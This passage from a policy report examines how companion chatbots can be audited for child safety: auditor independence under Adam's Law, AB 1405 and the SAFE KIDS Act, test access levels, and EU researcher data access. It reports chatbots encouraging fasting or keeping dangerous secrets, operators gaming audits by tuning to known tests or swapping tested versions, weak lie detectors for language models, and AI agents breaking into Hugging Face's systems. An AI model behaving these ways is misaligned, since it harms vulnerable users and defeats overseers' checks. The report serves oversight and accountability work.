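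Researchers can't ethically give suicidal teenagers a chatbot they suspect is harmful just to measure the harm. US rules for federally funded research on children generally require a parent's permission, and the child's own agreement if the child is old enough. They also tightly restrict studies that carry more than minimal risk and offer the child no benefit. A company's own A/B tests usually fall outside these rules. An operator may therefore be free to test a romantic persona on a million users without telling them, while a university would need an ethics board's approval to test it on 50 volunteers.

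Testing with simulated users removes most of this problem for acute dangers, and an operator should do it first. Juneja and Lomidze had a clinical psychologist review their simulated patients, and each patient scored in the severe or clinical range on standard questionnaires for its condition. The researchers acknowledge that such characters can't fully capture a real person's experience. A test with a simulated teenager can show that a chatbot encourages fasting, but not whether a real teenager would follow the advice.

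For slower effects, researchers can test whether restricting a feature protects users, instead of exposing them to it to see whether it causes harm. A trial could recruit teenagers who already use a companion chatbot, with their and their parents' consent, and randomly assign half to a version with memory off or a shorter daily limit. The other half would keep their current version, so the trial would not introduce anyone to a suspect feature. The trial would need rules for stopping early and a clinician to respond to emergencies. Researchers should make the change gradually and follow both groups for some weeks after the trial ends.

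Such a trial only works for features that teenagers already have. A new feature would first have to go through the staged release to adults, then be tested in small, closely supervised groups of older teenagers. Some parents and ethics boards will refuse even that. But if the operator then releases the feature to every teenager based on adult data, it exposes far more of them to the same unknown risk, without a comparison group or anyone assigned to stop the release.

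## Who counts as independent

An operator that tests its own chatbot can pick easy scenarios, a gentle simulated user, or a trial that ends before problems appear. Most proposals therefore have someone outside the company check the evidence. The proposals differ on who that should be, who pays them, and what they have to check.

### Four kinds of outsider

| Outsider | Who picks the question | Who pays | Who receives the answer |
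|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the company | The law sets the scope, and the auditor plans the work | The operator | The operator, which passes on a summary |
| Evaluator assigned by the state | A state agency, through its standards | A state fund, financed by operators' fees and public money | The agency and the public |
| Independent researcher | The researcher | Usually a university, foundation or public grant | Anyone who reads the study |
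| Regulator or prosecutor | The agency, within its legal powers | Taxpayers | The agency, and a court if the agency sues |

A hired auditor can read company files that a researcher never sees, but only has to check whether the company complied with the law. A researcher can study dangers that no law mentions. For example, De Freitas and colleagues examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, though no statute required them to. Unlike researchers, a regulator can force a company to answer questions, as the FTC did in 2025, but it may lack the staff or expertise to test many products itself.

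Some outsiders are hard to classify. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI ran a four-week ChatGPT trial together, so it was not an independent check on the company, even though university researchers took part. In early 2026, Common Sense Media joined OpenAI in proposing a California ballot measure on chatbots, which they later paused, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026). The alliance evidently did not stop Common Sense Media from rating ChatGPT for Teens harshly in October, but one case can't show that such ties are harmless.

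### California's two versions of the audit rule

The audit section of Adam's Law, section 21814, has two versions. Which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027. Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as Chapter 178 of that year's statutes. Ordinary California laws take effect on the following 1 January, so AB 1405 should just meet the deadline.

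As a result, the strictest wording in Adam's Law should never apply. The discarded version, which CalMatters reproduces alongside the other, would have:

- barred the operator and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other;
- barred the operator from making payment depend on the results;
- required the report to name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest;
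- required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

The version that should apply contains none of these rules and relies on AB 1405 to keep auditors independent. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, run by the state's Government Operations Agency. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law.

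A registered auditor can't have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. It can't audit its own work. People working on an audit can't seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit, or audit an area in which they held a position of responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months.

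AB 1405 does not expressly ban payment tied to results. It allows "reasonable compensation", but a bonus for a favourable report would probably count as a financial interest that impairs objectivity. AB 1405 therefore probably still bans such payment in practice, although the discarded wording would have left less room for dispute.

These rules clearly bar a consulting firm from auditing a crisis protocol it designed for an operator. They are harder to apply to a firm that sells the operator $10 million of unrelated advice every year and charges $300,000 for the audit. Its eligibility depends on whether the larger contract would reasonably be expected to affect its judgement, which the firm itself decides first.

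The lead auditor may also accept a job with the operator the week after the audit ends, as long as the two did not discuss it during the audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have imposed a 12-month wait. Legislators dropped the wait, so an auditor who hopes for a job still has a reason to be lenient.

Licensed accountants and their firms count as meeting AB 1405's independence rules if they follow their profession's standards. Those standards cover independence and competence, but accountants developed them mainly for financial work. An accounting firm would still need people who understand child development and chatbot testing.

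The timing leaves a more serious gap. Large operators with existing chatbots must have their first audit by 1 January 2029, the day auditor registration becomes compulsory. The agency doesn't have to open the registry before then, and AB 1405's rules apply to a "registered AI auditor". An operator could therefore have its first audit done in 2028 by an unregistered firm that those rules don't cover.

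Adam's Law still requires an "independent third-party auditor", and a court might read that phrase strictly. But the detailed rules on conflicts, self-review and job moves might not apply to the first round of audits, and the next regular audit comes two years later. The discarded version contained its own independence rules, which would have applied to the first round. The agency could fix most of this problem by opening the registry early and encouraging operators to use it.

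Newsom signed a second auditing law, SB 813, on the same day. It sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Adam's Law does not require operators to use a designated organisation.

### Choice by the company or by the state

The Future of Life Institute's model bill takes the choice of evaluator away from the operator.

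| | Adam's Law with AB 1405 | Model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The operator | A state agency, from a roster of at least five evaluators |
| Who pays | The operator, directly | A fund that collects fees scaled to the operator's size and starts with public money |
| Forbidden ties | Any that would reasonably be expected to impair independence | Any financial tie to the operator under evaluation |
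| Repeat work | No limit | At most two consecutive cycles for the same operator |
| Required expertise | The skills that the particular audit needs | AI safety testing, child safety and data privacy |
| Main task | Checking internal controls | Testing the chatbot against state standards |

An auditor that depends on the operator for its next contract has a reason to avoid a harsh report, even if nobody asks it to. The operator can also interview several firms and hire the one that seems least demanding. Under the model bill, the agency decides who gets the next assignment, so an evaluator does not lose business by being strict.

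The limit of two cycles is meant to stop an evaluator from becoming too close to a company, but the Future of Life Institute does not define a cycle. The bill requires a new evaluation after every substantive change. If each evaluation counts as a cycle, an operator that updates its model every month would need a new evaluator every two months, and each evaluator would have to learn the product from the beginning.

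State assignment has other weaknesses. The bill forbids financial ties to the operator under evaluation but not to its competitors, so a firm that earns most of its income from one chatbot company could evaluate that company's rival. The agency could also fill the roster with evaluators who are too friendly or too hostile to industry. An operator that is assigned an incompetent evaluator has no stated right to ask for another. A fairer rule would also forbid financial ties to competitors and let an operator object to an evaluator for a specific reason.

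### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that auditors' reports depend on who selects and pays them comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants already had to have regular pollution audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor.

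For 233 of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Other technicians revisited some of the plants, chosen at random, and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement that came mostly from the dirtiest plants.

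Under Adam's Law, the operator chooses the auditor and pays it directly. The trial first replaced these same two features of the old Gujarat system, which is a good reason to worry about lenient reports. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. A legislature that took over payment but let operators keep choosing their auditors might see a much smaller effect.

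The comparison with chatbots has other limits. A pollution auditor measures a physical quantity against a fixed legal limit, and a second technician can show that the first reading was wrong. An auditor of a chatbot's safety controls has to make more judgements, and another honest auditor might disagree with them. This could make bias harder to detect, and it makes a false-report rate harder to calculate. A large auditing firm may also worry more about its reputation than Gujarat's auditors did. The trial therefore supports a prediction about the direction of the bias in California, but not its size.

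The model bill includes state assignment and a central fund, but not the repeat checks or the reward for accuracy. Repeat checks would be fairly easy to add. A second team could rerun a random tenth of an evaluator's simulated conversations on the same version of the chatbot. Individual replies would vary, but a large difference in the rate of harmful replies would be a reason to investigate.

### Checking records or testing the chatbot

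An honest auditor can still miss a dangerous product if the audit doesn't include testing it. Adam's Law defines a child safety audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" that an operator needs to comply with the law. The auditor reports whether the operator has set up the right policies and followed them. The auditor also describes the operator's measures to reduce risk, including records of how the operator tested those measures. The law doesn't require the auditor to test the chatbot by sending it messages, but it doesn't forbid this.

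Under the model bill, the evaluator must try to make the chatbot fail and must run its tests separately from the operator's. The tests include simulated minors of different ages, long conversations and attempts to get around the safeguards.

Suppose an operator has a written crisis protocol, a senior manager responsible for it, and a record of 200 tests in which a simulated teenager says plainly that they want to die. The chatbot gave a hotline number in 198 of the tests, and the operator investigated the two failures and fixed the cause. An auditor who checks the protocol, the test records and the manager's authority could reasonably conclude that the controls exist and that staff follow them.

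A state-assigned evaluator then runs 300 conversations of 40 turns each. The simulated teenagers never use the word "suicide". One talks about giving away her belongings, and another gradually stops eating and asks the chatbot to keep it secret. In 70 conversations the chatbot agrees to keep a dangerous secret or encourages the behaviour. The chatbot fails the evaluation, although every document the auditor saw was accurate.

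This result is plausible because Juneja and Lomidze found a similar pattern in Replika's replies. A good auditor under Adam's Law might notice that the operator tested only explicit statements and question whether its measures were reasonable, but the law does not clearly require the auditor to do so.

Conversely, a chatbot might do well in the evaluator's tests because its current model is unusually cautious, while the operator has no procedure for testing updates and nobody with the authority to stop one. The next update could make the chatbot dangerous. A check of internal controls would find this weakness, which a test of the current version would miss. Ideally, a law would require both kinds of check, and the people doing them would need different skills.

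### The SAFE KIDS Act

The bill by Senators Curtis and Schiff combines the two. Under the U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act*, which has not become law, every company that offers a covered AI chatbot would pay for an independent audit each year. The auditor would have to:

- test the chatbot's actual replies through controlled test accounts, without using real children's conversations;
- follow FTC standards for adversarial testing on child safety;
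- use tests and anonymised, aggregated evidence to judge whether the safeguards work;
- assess compliance with the rest of the act, including parental settings, data handling and crisis protocols.

The FTC would set professional standards for auditors, including a code of conduct and conflict-of-interest safeguards. Auditors would need experience in AI systems, child development and child safety. This is more specific than AB 1405, which requires whatever expertise the audit calls for.

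To count as independent under the bill, an auditor must not have received funding, compensation or a gift from "a provider of an AI chatbot" in the previous three years. The quoted phrase seems to cover every chatbot company, not only the one under audit. The rule would prevent a firm from auditing OpenAI while working for Google, but it could also exclude a university laboratory that had accepted a small research grant from any chatbot company.

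The rule also conflicts with the bill's requirement that companies pay for their audits, because an auditor must certify that it will not receive compensation from a chatbot provider while conducting the audit. Under a literal reading, the company could pay only after the audit, and that payment would disqualify the auditor from further audits for three years. Since every company needs an audit every year, eligible auditors would soon run out.

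The FTC might interpret the rule to exclude ordinary audit fees, but changing the text would be better. Congress could exempt those fees or, as in the model bill, collect them in a fund that pays the auditor. The fund would also address the problem the Gujarat researchers found. As it stands, the bill doesn't say that the FTC would choose the auditor, so companies presumably would.

Another provision could weaken the testing requirement by letting a company satisfy the federal rule with an audit under a "comparable" state or foreign law, if the FTC agreed. For example, if the FTC accepted a California audit of internal controls, a company could avoid the federal product tests. The FTC should therefore accept such an audit only if the auditor also tested the chatbot.

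The bill defines a "qualified researcher" separately from an auditor. Researchers don't have to belong to a university if they can show relevant expertise, but they must convince the FTC that their purpose is legitimate, in the public interest and directly related to children's safety or well-being. Someone studying how chatbot memory affects lonely adults might therefore not qualify. Researchers would be independent of the companies, but the FTC would have some control over which questions they could study with audit data.

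### Whether enough qualified auditors exist

The business coalition behind the California Chamber of Commerce letter argued in April 2026 that the market for AI audits was not yet large enough. It said that companies subject to the European Union's Digital Services Act had spent millions of dollars on outside fees, partly because qualified auditors were scarce. It also argued that audits need clear standards and that no auditing firm has the expertise to judge a platform's effects on children.

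The Chamber had made a similar point about AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its representative called the bill premature and told legislators that a registry without objective standards for auditors would lead to uneven audits and distrust. At the same hearing, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses rely on. The comparison shows why outside checks are useful, but it doesn't resolve the Chamber's objection, because auditors of companion chatbots lack the kind of detailed rules that financial auditors apply.

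The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed AB 1405 and SB 813 because national and international standards were still developing, while OpenAI supported both bills, Xinhua reports. BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, also supported AB 1405, a bill that could bring it business.

The objection about expertise is strongest for slow psychological effects. If researchers can't yet establish whether using a companion chatbot for a year makes teenagers lonelier, an auditor can't establish it in a few weeks. The objection is much weaker for dangerous replies. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and FAR.AI, neither of which is an auditing firm, tested several companion products for such replies.

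AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Where there are none, auditors must rely on their own methods. They must give the state a written procedure and explain the basis for any claims that it is accurate. The state will publish both, with trade secrets redacted. An audit report must also state the limits of the audit, including gaps in the evidence. These rules let outsiders compare auditors' methods, but auditors do not have to pass an exam to register, and registration does not amount to state approval.

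Legislators originally planned to have California's Attorney General write regulations for chatbot audits, with the first audits due only after that, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a parallel bill. The business coalition objected to giving the Attorney General such broad power, and the enacted law does not require the regulations. Their absence met that demand but made it harder to resolve another industry complaint, that the standards were unclear.

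Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that could detect deception by the company. Their proposal covers the safety and security practices of leading AI developers, not companion chatbots, but similar levels would be useful here. A parent who reads that a chatbot "passed an audit" should be able to tell whether the auditor read the company's files for a week or tested the product throughout the year.

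The shortage could get worse as other states add requirements. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires major developers of the most advanced AI systems to undergo annual outside audits, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Those audits will need some of the same specialists.

The number of auditors a state needs depends on how its law is designed. Suppose a state adopted the model bill and had 60 chatbots to evaluate. With five evaluators on the roster, each would have to complete one evaluation a month to meet the annual minimum, not counting updates. The agency could add evaluators, but only if enough qualified people applied. Adam's Law needs far fewer auditors because audits normally recur every two years, one audit can cover several comparable chatbots, and smaller operators are exempt at first.

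Registration fees could also keep auditors out. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the AB 1405 programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The final law lets the agency set fees high enough to cover its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a small team of child-safety specialists probably couldn't. The final version may cost less, and legislators could use other public money to keep fees down.

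### The exemption for smaller operators

Until 1 January 2032, Adam's Law exempts an operator from the audit requirement if its gross revenue in the previous calendar year was below $500 million. The exemption reduces demand for auditors and protects startups from a large fixed cost. Exempt operators that admit children must still assess new and substantially modified chatbots from July 2027, but no outside auditor has to check those assessments for the first four and a half years.

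Revenue is a poor measure of risk. The threshold counts all of a company's revenue, so a very large company must audit even a little-used companion chatbot that admits children. A company whose only product is a companion app could have millions of teenage users and still be exempt. Specialist companies such as the maker of Replika probably earn far less than $500 million, so the exemption probably covers some of the chatbots that did worst in the Singapore tests.

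The wording may create a loophole for large companies too. It refers to the revenue of the "operator" and doesn't say whether a parent company's revenue counts. A large company could put its companion chatbot in a small subsidiary and claim the exemption. A court might look at who really makes the chatbot available, but legislators could settle the question by requiring that the whole corporate group's revenue be counted.

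A threshold based on the number of child users would match the risk better, although operators would have to estimate users' ages. Small operators could get a cheaper check instead of none. For example, the state could pay a university team to run the same few hundred simulated conversations on every companion chatbot that admits children. The team would need only test accounts and a modest budget. The state could then reserve full audits for large operators and for small ones whose chatbots did badly.

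## What auditors and researchers need to see and test

How much outsiders can discover about a chatbot depends on what the company lets them see and do. A university team with a few test accounts can find out how the chatbot replies to a simulated teenager in distress, but not what the company learned from experiments on its real users or whether an engineer warned against the release.

### Four levels of access

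- With **black-box access**, a tester can only send messages and read the replies, either through an ordinary account or through an API, a connection that lets a program send messages automatically.
- With **access to settings**, a tester can also see and change the choices that surround the model. For example, the tester can turn memory off, set the user's age or read the chatbot's standing instructions.
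- With **white-box access**, a tester can inspect the model itself, including its weights and the internal values it computes while producing a reply, and can retrain it to see what changes.
- With **access to records and staff**, an outsider can read design documents, experiment results, incident reports and conversation logs, and can question the people who made the decisions.

An outsider can have one of these kinds of access without the others. For example, an auditor might read every test report in the company's files but never exchange a message with the chatbot.

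Professional standards give a company's internal auditors unrestricted access to data, records, systems and staff, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). Outside auditors have to negotiate for each of these unless the law gives them a right to it. But outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that controlled tests miss, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out.

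### The limits of black-box testing

In early 2024, most outside audits of leading AI systems relied on black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was not enough. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so black-box testing can prove that a system has a failure but can't prove that it has none. A company that knows the test questions can also correct its system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

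A black-box tester can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a companion chatbot answers a suicidal message well, the tester can't tell whether the model replied carefully or a filter caught a dangerous draft. The difference matters because a filter that looks for the word "suicide" may miss a teenager who never uses it.

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy to illustrate what white-box access adds. An auditor who can only chat with a chatbot can collect examples of it changing its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor who can also see the numbers the model computes internally could train a simple program to predict from them whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the program failed, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot does not flatter users in this way.

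A companion chatbot with memory would rarely pass this test, because it has to keep track of what users say about themselves to work. The auditor would still need to read the chatbot's replies to see whether it uses that information to flatter users, since finding the information inside the model wouldn't show this.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives direct evidence of how the actual system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access alone is not enough. A chatbot audit is weak unless auditors both talk to the chatbot and examine other evidence.

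Later work has measured how much deeper access is worth. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained programs to act as auditors and varied how far each could see into a model, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The value of access depended on the question:

- **Estimating a difference between groups.** The programs estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. For all but the smallest programs, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a gap that can range from 0 to 1. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.
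- **Detecting lies by language models.** Here access mattered more. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, programs with 3,000 transcripts but no view of the model's inner layers scored 0.90 on average. Those with only 100 transcripts and a view of one inner layer scored 0.92.

Comparing a chatbot's rate of harmful replies with memory on and off resembles the first task, since both involve estimating a difference between two averages. More test conversations would therefore probably help auditors more than access to the model's weights. Auditors could use this in negotiations, because companies guard their weights much more closely than the ability to send messages.

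The lie detectors were also much less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, they averaged only 0.67 on these, compared with 0.99 on the kind they had trained on. An auditor shouldn't certify a chatbot as honest based on such a tool. Goyal and colleagues did not measure the value of documents or logs, which are often the only evidence of what a company knew.

### Matching the question to the access

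| Question | Access needed | How an outsider would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot discourage a child from leaving? | Black-box, with a child's account | Say goodbye many times and count the replies that try to prevent it |
| Does memory make replies about self-harm worse? | Settings | Run the same conversations with memory on and off |
| Does a safe reply come from the model or from a filter? | Settings | Turn the filter off and repeat the test |
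| Does the model internally represent something its replies don't reveal? | White-box | Examine its internal values |
| How often do real teenagers return at night to the same distressing subject? | Conversation logs | Count such patterns without identifying the users |
| Did the company know that a feature increased dependence? | Experiment results and staff | Read every relevant result and ask who saw it |

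A tester with a child's account can find out in an afternoon how a chatbot responds when the user tries to end a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues did a similar test for adult users of companion apps. But the tester can't tell from the replies whether the company intended the behaviour or knew how it affected people.

An A/B test of a chatbot's memory feature might find that memory raises the share of users who agree with "I would feel lost without this chatbot" from 6% to 9%. If the launch report mentions only a rise in daily visits, an auditor reading it will see nothing wrong. Auditors therefore need a list of every experiment on the feature, including abandoned ones, and the right to choose which results to open.

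Brundage and colleagues recommend several protections against selective disclosure, such as drawing random samples of logs, comparing private documents with public ones, and giving employees a safe way to report omissions. If a company refuses access without adequate reason, they want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. This would remove much of the benefit of hiding a bad result, but it doesn't help if the company never asked users about dependence, because the auditor can then report only that the evidence is missing.

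### Conditions for a fair test

Operators update chatbots often, so a test that runs for three weeks may cover several versions. The operator should give testers a fixed version of the whole system, including the model, its standing instructions, its filters and the software that stores memories.

Testers also need to turn the feature on and off while everything else stays the same. Users of some chatbots can switch memory off, but ordinary accounts rarely have a switch for flattery. The operator would have to build one or supply a second version of the chatbot without the change.

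Testers need accounts that the operator's systems treat as belonging to children. A researcher who types "I'm 14" into an adult's account may not get the product that children get. Under Adam's Law, for example, operators determine users' ages largely from information that an app store or operating system supplies. Some of these test accounts should be linked to a parent's account, because a parent can turn on features that are off by default.

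The accounts also need a history. Juneja and Lomidze note that companion apps often behave differently on a new account than on an established one. They found that most of these apps have no API, so they bought Replika subscriptions and wrote software to operate the website as a person would. That works for a study of nine simulated users, but it is slow and can break whenever the company redesigns a page.

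To test how a chatbot's memory works over a month of use, testers must either wait a month or make the chatbot treat each visit as if it were on a new day. An operator can let them do this by setting the date on their accounts. The operator should first check that the memory software works normally when the date is changed, since some systems may process memories overnight.

Usage limits can make a good test impossible. Suppose testers simulate 300 teenagers, each of whom visits 30 times and sends 20 messages per visit. That requires 180,000 replies, which would take six months on an account limited to 1,000 messages a day. Brundage and colleagues call for generous usage limits and enough computing power to repeat tests.

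Auditors and researchers also want secure test environments in which the company can't watch or influence the tests. A company that sees the scenarios could train its chatbot to handle them, which would make them useless for the next audit. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to try a system that protects both sides' secrets during a test. So far they have tried it only on small AI systems that were not in public use.

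In 2026, OpenAI restricted outside investigators' access even after its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't send queries to the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The incident didn't involve companion chatbots, but an auditor of a memory feature could face the same limits on time, scope and testing.

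### Checking that the tested version is the released one

An operator could give auditors a cautious version of its chatbot and release a different one. It could also change a filter between the test and the launch without intending to deceive anyone. Brundage and colleagues include a check for such differences in the second of their four levels of assurance.

One way to check that the released system matches the tested one is to record a digital fingerprint of each file in the tested system. Even a tiny change to a file changes its fingerprint, so an auditor can compare fingerprints from before and after launch. But the auditor must either trust that the fingerprinted files are the ones used in the public version or have enough access to the company's servers to confirm it.

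Auditors can also repeat a random part of the test after launch through ordinary accounts that the company doesn't know about. They should compare rates of harmful replies, because individual replies vary. This check needs no access to company files, but it comes only after the public has the feature.

An experiment by Goyal and colleagues supports using more than one check. They simulated a dishonest developer that answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Programs that saw only a yes-or-no output did no better than chance at identifying the false answers. When they could also see all the model's inner layers, their average score rose to about 0.7. Substitution should be easier to detect in a real audit, because the experiment used tiny models and a chatbot's long replies reveal more than a single yes or no.

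### Studying conversation logs without exposing users

Auditors and researchers can use logs to see how a feature works in real life, but the logs may contain things that users have told nobody else. Removing names offers limited protection, because a neighbour can easily recognise a teenager who describes her school, her swimming team and her brother's arrest.

The safest approach is aggregation, in which the company releases only totals. It might report the share of users aged 13 to 15 who mention self-harm after midnight, with and without memory. Very small totals can still identify someone, so companies usually leave out small groups, which hides the rarest harms. Outsiders also have to trust the company's count and can't find patterns that nobody thought to count.

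Approved researchers read individual conversations in a secure room, which may be a physical office or an isolated computer system, and can't copy anything. Brundage and colleagues point to the "clean rooms" that companies use to share sensitive files before a merger. Researchers can discover unexpected problems this way, but strangers still read private conversations, usually without the users' specific consent. The method is also slow, and other researchers can't easily check the results.

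Automated classification reduces how much of the chat logs people have to read. An AI model labels each conversation inside the company's systems, and outsiders see only the labels. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar AI analysis for other material too sensitive to share.

Classifier errors especially matter when the harm is rare. An estimated one in 1,400 ChatGPT users may show signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 1.4 million users, it would correctly flag 900 people and wrongly flag almost 14,000. Someone would have to read a sample of conversations to discover that only 6% of the flags were right.

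Finally, users can donate their chats. Researchers then have the users' consent and complete conversations, and can sometimes interview them about what happened next. California's privacy law already lets people request their personal information, and Adam's Law preserves parents' right to request a child's. But donors, like people who post about their chatbots online, may not be typical users, and someone who is ashamed may delete the worst messages before donating. Donated chats also contain private information about friends and relatives who never agreed to share it.

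A good study would combine these methods. A classifier could first search all the logs. In a secure room, a few approved researchers could then read a random sample that includes conversations the classifier marked as harmless. They would publish only totals. Donated chats could help them decide what to look for.

### What auditors can see under Adam's Law

The operator must give its auditor "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit, according to the text reproduced by CalMatters. Which documents are necessary depends on what the auditor must report. The report must describe how the operator tested its safety measures, so the auditor has a clear right to those test records.

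Auditors' right to see product experiments is less clear. Suppose an A/B test showed that a new goodbye message made children stay longer. The law requires reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks, and the auditor has to describe the operator's controls for this duty, so the auditor has a strong argument for seeing the result. The operator might refuse, arguing that an audit of internal controls doesn't require data about user engagement. The law doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute during the audit, although the auditor could record the refusal as a gap in the evidence.

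The access clause mentions only documentation. It gives the auditor no express right to use test accounts or a fixed version of the chatbot, to inspect the model's weights, or to interview staff. An auditor can ask for these rights in its contract, but the operator doesn't have to agree.

It is also uncertain whether auditors may read the conversation logs that operators must preserve, because the law doesn't explicitly allow it. An operator must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years when it warns a parent about an imminent risk of suicide, or when it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. These logs would be among the most useful records for an auditor to study.

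To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, privacy or public safety, the operator can make the auditor review documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and removal. These limits make sense for a child's messages about self-harm, but are harder to justify for a spreadsheet of 2,000 test results with no personal information, because an auditor who can't copy the figures may be unable to recalculate the failure rate.

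The law doesn't explicitly require that auditors still be able to do their job under such restrictions. A court might read that requirement into the right of access, but legislators could state it directly. For instance, they could let auditors run their own calculations on the operator's computers and keep sealed notes there. The operator already has to keep the audit documents for as long as it offers the chatbot and for five years afterwards, so a later investigator could check the auditor's work.

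Independent researchers get none of this access. Oduro recommends that states create a clear process for researchers to study chatbot behaviour. Oduro also wants companies to document changes to their models and record the risks their systems detect and how the systems respond.

### Researchers' access in the European Union

The European Union gives researchers a legal right that California doesn't. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

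The act offers two routes, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains. Coimisiún na Meán is Ireland's media regulator, and it handles many of the requests because most of the largest platforms have their European base in Ireland. For data that is already public, researchers apply directly to the company. For data that only the company holds, they apply to a national regulator to become "vetted researchers". They must:

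- belong to a research organisation;
- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose their funding;
- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential;
- show that the data and the period of access are necessary and proportionate;
- study risks to society in the EU and what companies do about them;
- publish their results free of charge.

The public route is of little use for companion chatbots because most conversations are private. Researchers can get internal documentation through the vetted route, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre. This might include some of the experiment records that a black-box tester can't see.

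Researchers apply through an online portal, and the regulator in the country where the company is based decides whether to approve the application. If it approves, it sends the company a formal request for the data. The company can suggest how to provide access, but the regulator decides, under the detailed rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Researchers might receive the data through an API or have to work in a secure computer system, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access* by HAKOM, Croatia's communications regulator. The company must also document the data, including any changes to it.

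#### Whether the law covers chatbots

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This was the first such designation of an AI chatbot, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The additional duties begin only in January 2027, so as of early December 2026 researchers can't yet use Article 40 of the Digital Services Act to obtain data from ChatGPT.

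It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. They think the chat function could still be covered, because the act also requires companies to assess risks from "related systems". If regulators disagree, researchers could get data about how ChatGPT chooses news sources but not about how it talks to lonely teenagers.

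Most specialist companion apps are too small to meet the EU threshold. Juneja and Lomidze cite an estimate of about 542,000 monthly users for Replika, which would be just over 1% of the threshold even if all of them lived in the EU.

#### What early requests show

Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the application after about 80 working days (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*).

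The application failed five of the seven criteria. The researchers worked full time at two Dutch universities, but they couldn't prove their status because they submitted documents in the wrong language. The regulator also found weaknesses in their evidence on independence, data security, the need for the data, and how they would publish results without exposing personal information. The researchers concluded that applicants should treat a request as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and data protection staff from the start.

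Their application was an early one, and they accept much of the blame. But other researchers were also waiting. By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained data, according to a Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that the Commission and national regulators had met with companies the day before to help launch the first requests.

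Vermeulen and Lemoine report that by September the campaign and research group AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites. It is unclear whether Google had delivered the data by then.

#### Why Article 40 does not reach unreleased features

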